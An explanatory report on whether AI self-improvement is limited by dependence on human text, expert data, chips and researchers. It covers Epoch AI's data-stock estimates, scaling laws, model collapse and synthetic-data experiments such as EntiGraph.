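# How far dependence on human data and infrastructure limits AI self-improvement

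## What AI development takes from people

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with making the next ones. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a thought experiment. It became a practical subject once AI systems began to do part of the work at the companies that build them. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude models write about 80 per cent of the company's code. These companies still depend heavily on people. Their models learn from text and demonstrations that people made and run on chips that people design and manufacture, and human staff decide what to try next. It is disputed whether any of this would hold back self-improving AI systems.

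### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the network's outputs. Developers and data workers first collect raw material from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a standard format, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The network then goes through pretraining, the broadest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text slightly shorter on average than an English word.

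People supply nearly all the raw material for pretraining, including books, forum arguments, news and program code, though hardly any of them wrote it for that purpose. Because this text is a by-product of other activity, it is cheap, but developers cannot simply order more of it. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens.

A pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it more useful, and developers commission people to do much of the work. These people write example answers, rate the model's attempts and devise tasks for it to practise on. Much of the newer effort goes into reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces, programs or games with a scoring rule. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies'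 spending on outside data has climbed to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing power. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier developers, told the publication that human expertise is the main constraint. To train models against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will process), the company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, who are in limited supply.

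The training run that produces a public model is a small part of the total effort. Researchers first test ideas about the network's design, data mixture and training method, usually at smaller scale, and abandon many of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest was experimental compute, meaning training that did not directly affect the numbers inside a released product. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

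All of this needs chips and data centres. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5, so the trend has depended on investors at least as much as on engineers. It also depends on skills that nobody has written down. In a thought experiment he gave the publication Transformer, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, imagined every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wearing a camera and narrating their job for an AI to learn from. Reed suspects that it would take months of recordings just to begin, and that the first attempt would fail anyway.

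Finally, somebody has to decide which experiments should get compute and which results to believe. Researchers call skill at this "research taste". Cunningham and colleagues give a lack of it as one reason AI agents might help with some parts of research but leave human labour as the bottleneck in the rest. The share of code that an AI system writes is weak evidence of its research taste, because writing the code for an experiment is a different job from choosing the experiment.

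### What people mean by self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and, Cunningham and colleagues think, plausibly coined it. Good had written "unquestionably", but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the argument as a question of how much further improvement an AI system gets back when it puts its intelligence into improving itself. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that went critical in Chicago in 1942. The reaction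 depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron gives rise. The reaction keeps growing if k is above one and dies away if k is below one. An AI system in the latter position gets less and less from each round of improvement, an outcome Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle".

The Chicago pile had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the slow decay of fission products, and k would have been below one without them. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky explicitly said that the pile is not an argument about AI, but it illustrates how a slow ingredient can limit the speed of a self-sustaining process. Some researchers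 expect human data or human-built chip factories to play roughly that role in AI self-improvement.

Current authors disagree about what recursive self-improvement is. Two of the economists behind the 2026 paper surveyed definitions in a July research note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. All the definitions they surveyed involve some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. For some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, any such feedback counts. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. But *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a newsletter in which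 Clark distinguished this autonomous, "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories merely become more productive at a compounding rate.

Whether AI self-improvement has started depends on the definition. It started years ago under the loosest definition, but has not happened under Favaro and Clark's strict one. The METR researchers stopped using the term in a technical sense and instead ask how strong the feedback is. The loose definition is the most useful for studying human inputs, because the strict one assumes that people are no longer involved.

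In a software intelligence explosion, AI-made improvements in software accelerate AI progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the training compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AI systems do the research, the amount of AI labour is the compute set aside for research multiplied by the efficiency with which the systems use it. A better algorithm then lets the same chips do more research, which may produce a still better algorithm without anyone having to build a new factory.

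People who expect very fast change tend to start with software because improving it avoids the slowest piece of infrastructure. Software progress still requires data and compute for experiments. It is also not guaranteed to accelerate, since good ideas may become harder to find faster than a growing AI workforce can compensate.

### A ceiling, a lower speed or a steady pace

The claim that AI depends on human data can mean that this dependence caps how capable AI can become, slows its progress, or keeps that progress from ever accelerating. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

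Here, a capability "accelerates" only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. A capability that doubles every year adds more each year than the year before, but its growth rate is constant, so it does not count as accelerating.

A 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, shows what that would look like. The philosopher Toby Ord retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose AI systems could do all the labour needed to keep doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Nobody expects a real process to follow the series to its end, but the first few terms are useful. The table below uses illustrative numbers to apply the same halving to the time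 between generations of AI models. It starts from a gap of twelve months and assumes that each generation is twice as capable as the last on some agreed measure.

| Effect of the dependence | Months between generations | Months to reach the fourth new generation | Further months to reach the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| Progress runs at half speed | 24, 12, 6, 3 … | 45 | 2.8 |
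| Progress does not accelerate | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 48 | 48 |
| Every generation takes three extra months | 15, 9, 6, 4.5 … | 34.5 | 13.4 |
| Capability stops at four times the starting level | 12, 6, then no better model | never | never |

Dependence on people could halve the speed of AI development while still letting it accelerate, or it could prevent acceleration altogether. In both cases the fourth generation arrives after nearly four years, within three months of the same date, so a forecast of that date alone could not distinguish them. The next four generations take less than three months if development is accelerating at half speed, and another four years if it isn't accelerating. A dependence that only slows development therefore causes most of its delay at the beginning and adds very little later.

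The capped series keeps pace with the unhindered one for eighteen months and then stops. Fast progress today is therefore no evidence against a ceiling, and progress may not slow before reaching one. Ord counts training data among the possible ceilings, because existing data leaves out much of what people know but never put into words. A highly intelligent system could still have no way to acquire certain skills.

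The series with three extra months per generation is perhaps the most realistic. The gaps between generations keep shrinking, so at first the extra months seem only to delay progress. But the gaps can never fall below three months, and as they approach that floor, the acceleration fades into steady exponential growth. Ord thinks a floor of this kind is particularly likely. Some feedback loops, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, take seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips could take decades. Any step that people must perform for every generation and cannot hurry would set such a floor. Steady growth can still be fast. In Ord's example, AI that speeds up research tenfold and then never accelerates again would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

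All real growth levels off eventually, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn any explosive growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. They also say that nobody knows when those frictions will set in, so most of the argument remains unresolved.

Published arguments do not always distinguish a limit on AI capabilities from a delay in reaching them. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Yang writes that human creators cap AI capabilities in three ways: models learn inefficiently from small specialised collections of text, human data is finite, and developers use only the algorithms that human researchers manage to find. The inefficiency looks more like a hindrance than a cap, because a model that learns inefficiently can still learn. The finite supply of human data is a cap only if nothing can replace it. Reed's objection, as Transformer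 reports it, is about speed, since small frictions in gathering data would lengthen the takeoff by several years. Tom Davidson, of the think tank Forethought, makes the distinction in the title of *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and adds in brackets that they will slow it down. Reed and Davidson usually appear on opposite sides, but both accept a delay, and much of their disagreement is over its length.

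### Where the evidence comes from

Nine cases provide evidence about how AI development depends on people. Epoch AI has estimated how much human text remains for pretraining, and experiments have tested whether model-written text can replace it. Training on tasks that a computer can check tests whether models need human demonstrations and ratings. Developers still buy expert judgement where no automatic check exists, and the business of Mercor, which sells it to them, gives an idea of how much they buy.

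Anthropic's measurements of its own research test the dependence on human researchers, including their research taste. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, test the need for experiments by estimating how easily research labour can replace compute. The experience of Chinese developers under export controls tests the need for advanced chips. The remaining two cases concern acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues model labour, data and compute together to find out whether the feedback from AI improving AI is strong enough for progress to speed up without growth in outside inputs. Davidson considers only the need for data, and argues that it would delay an acceleration but not end it.

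## Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining human text

Nobody keeps a catalogue of what people have written online, so any figure for how much is left has to come from sampling. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) produced the estimate of 300 trillion tokens in *Will we run out of data?* and compared it with how much text developers were likely to want. They expected the largest training runs to use all the available text sometime between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, so part of the forecast can now be checked.

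### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for the public web. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text, and used the number of results Google reported for each to estimate the size of the index. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was their median estimate, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages because different words gave very different answers.

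The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, 250 billion such pages contain roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers also ran a simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each number, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of internet users by the amount each one writes. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens, but it includes material that search engines cannot reach, so they treated it as an upper bound.

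Two adjustments turn 510 trillion into 300 trillion, one lowering the figure and the other raising it. The first lowers it because much web text adds nothing to a model or makes it worse. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, models did best when trained on only half of the text left after ordinary filters had removed duplicates and junk. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could ignore all but 10 to 40 per cent of the web's text without losing much.

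The other adjustment is for repetition, since a model can learn more from a text by going through it again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in 2023. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, further passes help until about the sixteenth, and there is nothing left to gain after the fortieth. In the equation they fitted, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also discusses, the value of each repeat decays exponentially. With U distinct tokens and R repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of text is

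D = U × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−R/c))]

where c is a constant fitted to experiments. While R is small compared with c, D is close to U × (1 + R), as if every repeat were new text. However many repeats follow, D never exceeds U × (1 + c).

Villalobos and colleagues assume that training on the same text repeatedly multiplies the effective stock by two to five. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives about 300 trillion. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion therefore corresponds to only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

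### From a quantity of text to a date

Between 2010 and 2024 the datasets used to train notable language models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and by 2024 the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. The researchers estimate that the web's text grows by at most 10 per cent a year. Because demand grows so much faster than supply, the date when the text runs out depends little on the exact size of the stock. If datasets kept growing at the same rate, a stock ten times as large would last only about two and a half years longer, so the researchers can give a six-year window even though the size of the stock is so uncertain.

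The researchers averaged this trend with a second projection, which started from compute and used two rules of thumb. The first comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a model predicts text best when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the network's adjustable numbers). Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal. The second is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

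Suppose a developer follows both rules and uses all 300 trillion tokens. The model has 300 trillion ÷ 20 = 15 trillion parameters, and training it takes

6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 operations.

Epoch AI's researchers published an estimate that training on all the available human text would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP. They based this on a projected stock of about 400 trillion tokens at the time a training run first uses all of it, and on compute rising with the square of the amount of text. They expected a training run of that size in 2028, which was also their median year for the stock being fully used.

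In practice developers often depart from the 20-token rule, because it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper every time somebody uses it, and extra text makes up for much of the lost size. Researchers call this overtraining. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. That is 214 tokens per parameter, about eleven times the rule. Overtraining lets a developer use up the same 300 trillion tokens with far less compute:

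| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Operations needed to use 300 trillion tokens | Epoch AI's projected year of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2028 |
| 100 (overtrained 5 times) | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2027 |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100 times) | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2025 |

The run in the middle row needs a fifth of the compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a developer can reach that amount about fourteen months sooner.

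### Why the 2022 forecast was wrong

Epoch AI had previously published a much earlier date. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median estimates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They acknowledged that these dates rested on "unrealistic assumptions", including no major innovation in data efficiency, and they gave only a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

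Epoch AI had originally estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, split roughly evenly between scraped web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Developers reached that quantity in 2024, about when predicted, and Llama 3 alone used 15 trillion tokens. They could continue past it because the estimate was far too low. Penedo and colleagues had shown in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised Epoch AI's estimate fivefold. The repetition experiments raised it by another factor of two to five.

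Both corrections came from learning to use text that researchers had previously ignored or read only once, rather than from finding more text. The estimated stock therefore depends partly on technique, and the 300 trillion figure may turn out to be as provisional as the 10 trillion was. But a combined improvement of ten to twenty-five times moved the median date by only about four years, so continuing to delay that date would require more improvements of this kind.

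### "Peak data" and the forecast in late 2026

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it "will unquestionably end". He said that compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He also spoke of "peak data" and compared data to fossil fuels (McKay, *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*). Elon Musk made the stronger claim that AI training had already exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects that claim as the wrong way to think about the matter.

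Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, since Llama 3 had used a twentieth of the estimated stock. Sutskever's remarks are more defensible as a point about growth rates, because web text grows by 3 per cent a year, far more slowly than compute, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). A year after the talk, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

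It has become harder to know how much text the leading models use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the datasets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the figures for several of their largest systems. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still does, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for its larger model, Pro, and 32 trillion for the smaller one, Flash. If datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, a 2026 model would have used about 86 trillion.

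A developer starting from 33 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028 if its datasets grew at the old rate, or in the early 2030s if they grew at the slower rate seen between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4. Both dates fall inside or close to Epoch AI's window, but two models from two companies are weak evidence, and the firms with the most compute may be using much larger datasets.

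DeepSeek-V4 also shows how far overtraining has gone. Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any one token, so it was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, more than thirty times the compute-optimal ratio. Flash was trained on about 2,500. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues' rule describes models that use every parameter on every token. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters, Pro's ratio is almost exactly the compute-optimal 20. By the formula above, training Pro took about 10^25 operations. A compute-optimal run on Epoch AI's whole stock would use nine times as much text and nearly 3,000 times as much compute.

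Meanwhile, website owners have been restricting access to their text. A December 2024 feature in Nature describes an audit by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, who looked at the best and most heavily used web text in three popular datasets. The share of tokens that owners had barred crawlers from collecting rose from under 3 per cent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 per cent in 2024. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over training data and later licensed its articles to Amazon.

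By the same arithmetic, the restrictions would bring the date forward by less than six months even if they removed a third of the entire stock. They may mainly affect who can get the text, and Longpre expects academics, who cannot pay for licences, to suffer most.

New web pages are also less likely to be written by humans, so growth of the web no longer implies growth in the stock of human text. Stanford HAI cites research by the firm Graphite suggesting that, from January 2025, AI systems generated more than half of newly published online content. DeepSeek's engineers filter out mass-produced AI-generated pages.

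Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold something like 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and that adding all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would also violate users' privacy on a vast scale, and rival companies control different parts of it. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words of new text a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

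Estimates for video vary enormously with the counting method. Villalobos and colleagues counted each second of video as 30 tokens, which puts the world's online video at 1,350 trillion tokens, too little to change their conclusion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead compared raw data volumes and estimated that a four-year-old has taken in fifty times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens of text. At 30 tokens per second, what the child has seen would equal about 2 billion tokens, thousands of times less than the model's text. Experiments would have to show how much a model can learn about language and reasoning from video, and the 30-token figure is only a guess.

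### One route among several

AI capabilities improved faster over the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trend lines to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used a separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that line rose two to three times as steeply as the line for other models. Developers trained reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning, which depends more on tasks than on text.

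The three measures that showed acceleration emphasize mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, so the speed-up may be narrower than it looks. Reasoning models also still begin with pretraining on human text. But the speed-up happened even though the amount of text was no longer multiplying each year, as it had during earlier progress.

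The equation behind the 20-token rule helps to explain what a shortage of text does. Researchers approximate a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If D stops growing, the last term stays where it is, but a developer can still shrink the middle one by making the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues worked this through with D fixed at 300 trillion. Larger models kept improving by as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would normally deliver, and then levelled off. Getting there took between a hundred and a thousand times more compute, enough for three to six further years of slowing progress. This is a real ceiling, but only for a developer who makes models bigger and changes nothing else.

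Better training methods can raise it. Kim and colleagues restricted themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked what unlimited compute could do with them. The standard recipe, with more passes and more parameters, eventually made the models worse, because they fitted the peculiarities of the training text too closely. (The repetition formula above cannot reproduce this. Muennighoff and colleagues had left most such runs out when they fitted it.)

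Two old techniques worked much better. One is weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, which Kim and colleagues set about thirty times higher than usual. The other is training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two techniques combined. In a separate test on mathematical text, training with these techniques on 4 billion tokens gave better results than the usual method did with 73 billion.

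A fivefold saving in text offsets a little under two years of dataset growth at the old rate. Kim and colleagues predict by extrapolation that the saving will hold at full scale, but this is uncertain because DeepSeek used over 160,000 times as much text as they did. Such research has since become common. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) assumes that the amount of text is now fixed and that developers will use additional compute to repeat it, paraphrase it or distil from it. Selecting text carefully also helps. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3, which did well with substantially less text than its leading competitors, though it scored 78 per cent on a 2025 mathematics contest where they scored above 90. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the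 real world.

Under the compute-optimal rule, the demand for text depends on compute. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so the compute for a training run, and therefore the ideal amount of text, need not grow much. A shortage of text would hurt most where developers keep buying chips and want ever larger datasets to go with them. Better algorithms might require more text per parameter, but AI researchers could respond by finding ways to learn more from the same text, which is a software problem.

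## Training models on text written by models

A developer that runs short of human text could train its next model on the output of its current one, since language models can write far more text than people do. Researchers call such output synthetic data. Published experiments on this approach have produced different results. In some, models trained on their predecessors' writing get worse with each generation and end up producing nonsense. In others, models learn faster from a mixture of human and synthetic text than from human text alone. The results differ largely because of what the experimenters did with the human text and whether anything besides the model contributed to the synthetic text.

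### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known failure. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to generate a continuation of each block, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on this dataset and used that copy to generate another dataset for the next model.

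The researchers tested each generation of models on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. But when they kept a random tenth of the original articles in every generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

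Despite its name, model collapse would be gradual. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* points out that the affected models would drift, losing unusual material first, rather than simply stop working. Suppose that one document in a million mentions a certain rare disease. A model that imitates human text perfectly and writes a million documents still has a 37 per cent chance of never mentioning it. If that happens, the next model, trained only on those documents, learns nothing about the disease and cannot pass anything on.

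A bell curve goes through the same process and is simple enough to calculate. Take the true distribution of some quantity, draw 100 samples from it, and fit a new bell curve to them by the standard method (maximum likelihood). Then throw the samples away, draw 100 more from the new curve, and fit again. Samples lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow:

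expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance

After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37 per cent. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13 per cent. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each fit inherits the previous fit's error and adds its own. Eventually the curve becomes a narrow spike at a location determined by chance.

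### Keeping the old data

In this example, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, whereas old pages on the internet mostly stay online as new ones are added. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained language models on short children's stories, and other kinds of generative model on molecules and pictures of faces. Error grew from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed bounded when the output was added to it.

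The bell curve shows why. Let each generation add 100 new samples to the pool and then fit a curve to the whole pool. In generation t the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its random error moves the average by only 1/t as much as it would alone. Treating the variance σ² as constant, the squared errors add up to

(σ²/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (σ²/100) × π²/6

The total never exceeds 1.64 times the error of the first fit. When new data replaces the old, every batch counts in full, and the sum is (σ²/100) × t, which grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same two patterns for linear regression, including the factor of π²/6. The table below gives exact values for the bell curve, including the effect of its narrowing. Drift is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the fitted and true centres, in units of the original standard deviation.

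| Generations | Variance left, replacing | Drift, replacing | Variance left, accumulating | Drift, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.10 | 99% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.31 | 98.5% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.80 | 98.4% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.00 | 98.4% | 0.13 |

By the hundredth generation, real samples make up only 1 per cent of the accumulated pool, yet the curve is only slightly worse than the first. A small share of real data therefore does not by itself cause collapse. But a hundred times as much data has not improved the curve either. Accumulation protects a model from the effects of training on its own output, but a developer who wants a better model needs something else as well.

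In reality new human text also keeps arriving. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed a process in which every round adds some fresh human data and some output from the latest model to everything that came before. Two numbers matter in their theorem. One is α, the human share of each new batch. The other is p, which describes how fast the learning method improves on clean data: with n clean examples, its error is at most proportional to n^(−p). After t rounds of contaminated training, the error is at most proportional to

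t^(−min(p, α))

with an extra logarithmic factor if p and α are equal. The model therefore converges on the true distribution however small α is, provided that it is above zero. If α is larger than p, contamination does not even change the rate.

Convergence can be very slow, though. Suppose p is 0.5. If more than half of each new batch is human, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds, the same as with clean data. If only a tenth is human, it takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many. Real training may do better than the guarantee. But Graphite estimates that AI systems produce over half of newly published online content, which suggests that the slow case could come to apply to developers who do not filter.

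The theorem also assumes an endless supply of fresh human data, so it doesn't show that models can do without people. The model converges on the distribution of that data, and Wang and colleagues show that if the data has a fixed bias, the model converges on the biased distribution. The best possible result is a perfect imitation of human writing, which would be a great achievement but isn't obviously self-improvement.

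### Rearranging human text

Synthetic text has nonetheless improved models in several careful experiments. The gain can come from at least three sources. The model that writes the text may put human knowledge into a form that is easier to learn from, it may pass on abilities that the student model lacks, or something outside both models may add information. A single experiment often mixes these sources, which have quite different implications for self-improvement.

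Two experiments in Yang's thesis largely isolate the benefit of rearrangement. One concerns how to teach a model the contents of a few documents, such as a company's private files. Training directly on so little text teaches a model surprisingly little. For example, a model that has read "A is B" many times may still fail to answer a question that requires "B is A".

Yang used 265 articles and short books, containing 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Without seeing the texts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered 39.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Further training on the texts themselves lowered its score. Training on repeated paraphrases of the texts helped only a little, and the benefit of additional paraphrases quickly shrank.

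A method called EntiGraph worked much better. It has a language model list the important people, places and ideas in a text, then write about how pairs and triples of them relate. GPT-4 turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million this way, and training on these raised the score to 56.2 per cent. A system that could look up passages from the original texts while answering scored 60.4 per cent. EntiGraph achieved about four fifths of the improvement that looking up passages gave, without access to the texts while answering.

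Since GPT-4 was far stronger than the student, it might have added knowledge of its own to the synthetic text. Yang therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of the student's size, as the writer. The scores were lower throughout, but they rose with the amount of synthetic text at the same rate as they had with GPT-4's text. With 334 million tokens, the student outscored GPT-4 answering from memory. Using a stronger writer improved the scores, but most of the effect did not depend on it.

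A toy model shows how rearranging a source text can teach a learner something without adding facts. Suppose the source links A to B in one place and B to C in another. A learner that only memorises what it reads will know both links but not how A relates to C. It can learn that third relation from text that states it explicitly.

In the same toy model, synthetic text can only connect entities that a chain of facts in the source already joins, so there is a ceiling on what it can teach. If each entity has λ recorded relations on average, a very large source can connect at most a share (1 − ρ)² of all pairs of entities, where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). The ceiling is about 63 per cent with two relations per entity and about 88 per cent with three. Adding facts to the source would raise the ceiling, while adding synthetic text only brings the learner closer to it.

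While EntiGraph taught an already trained model about a few books, Yang's other experiment tested whether a model could improve its own pretraining without a stronger model writing the text. The method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, first pretrains a model on a fixed collection of documents. It then finds pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it, and trains the model to write one given the other. Finally, the model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a new model trains on the original and new documents together.

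The synthetic documents are new texts rather than paraphrases of real ones. Given a forum post reviewing coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. In the smallest experiment, 15 per cent of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2 per cent of real documents. With the largest model, the rate for synthetic documents fell to 6.5 per cent.

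Yang compared three ways of training on the same number of tokens. The baseline repeated the human text 20 times. The synthetic version replaced some of those repeats with new synthetic documents. The third, the "oracle", had access to far more human text. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions, and how much of the oracle's advantage over the baseline the synthetic text recovered. The last column makes the same comparison for perplexity on a separate collection of web text.

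| Model size and training tokens | Distinct human tokens | Baseline accuracy | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more human text | Share recovered, questions | Share recovered, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% | about 52% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 48% | about 17% |
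| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% | about 29% |

The synthetic version beat the baseline on every measure at every scale, so the improvement is real, but how it changes with scale is less clear. On the questions, the method seems to recover more as the experiments get larger. On perplexity, which Yang describes as the more fundamental measure, it recovers much less in the two larger experiments than in the smallest. Differences of about a point on a set of questions are also noisy, since the synthetic version of the larger 3-billion-parameter run beat the oracle on two of the six sets. The comparison also matches the number of training tokens without counting the compute needed to generate the synthetic ones.

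The experiment also relied on a small outside model to decide which documents resembled each other, though that model wrote none of the text. Even so, the result is good evidence that a model can help make a better model from the same human text. Yang attributes the gain to a weakness of current neural networks, which fail to connect facts that they learn from separate documents. A network without this weakness would gain less. The experiment covered only one round, so it provides little evidence about how much later rounds would add.

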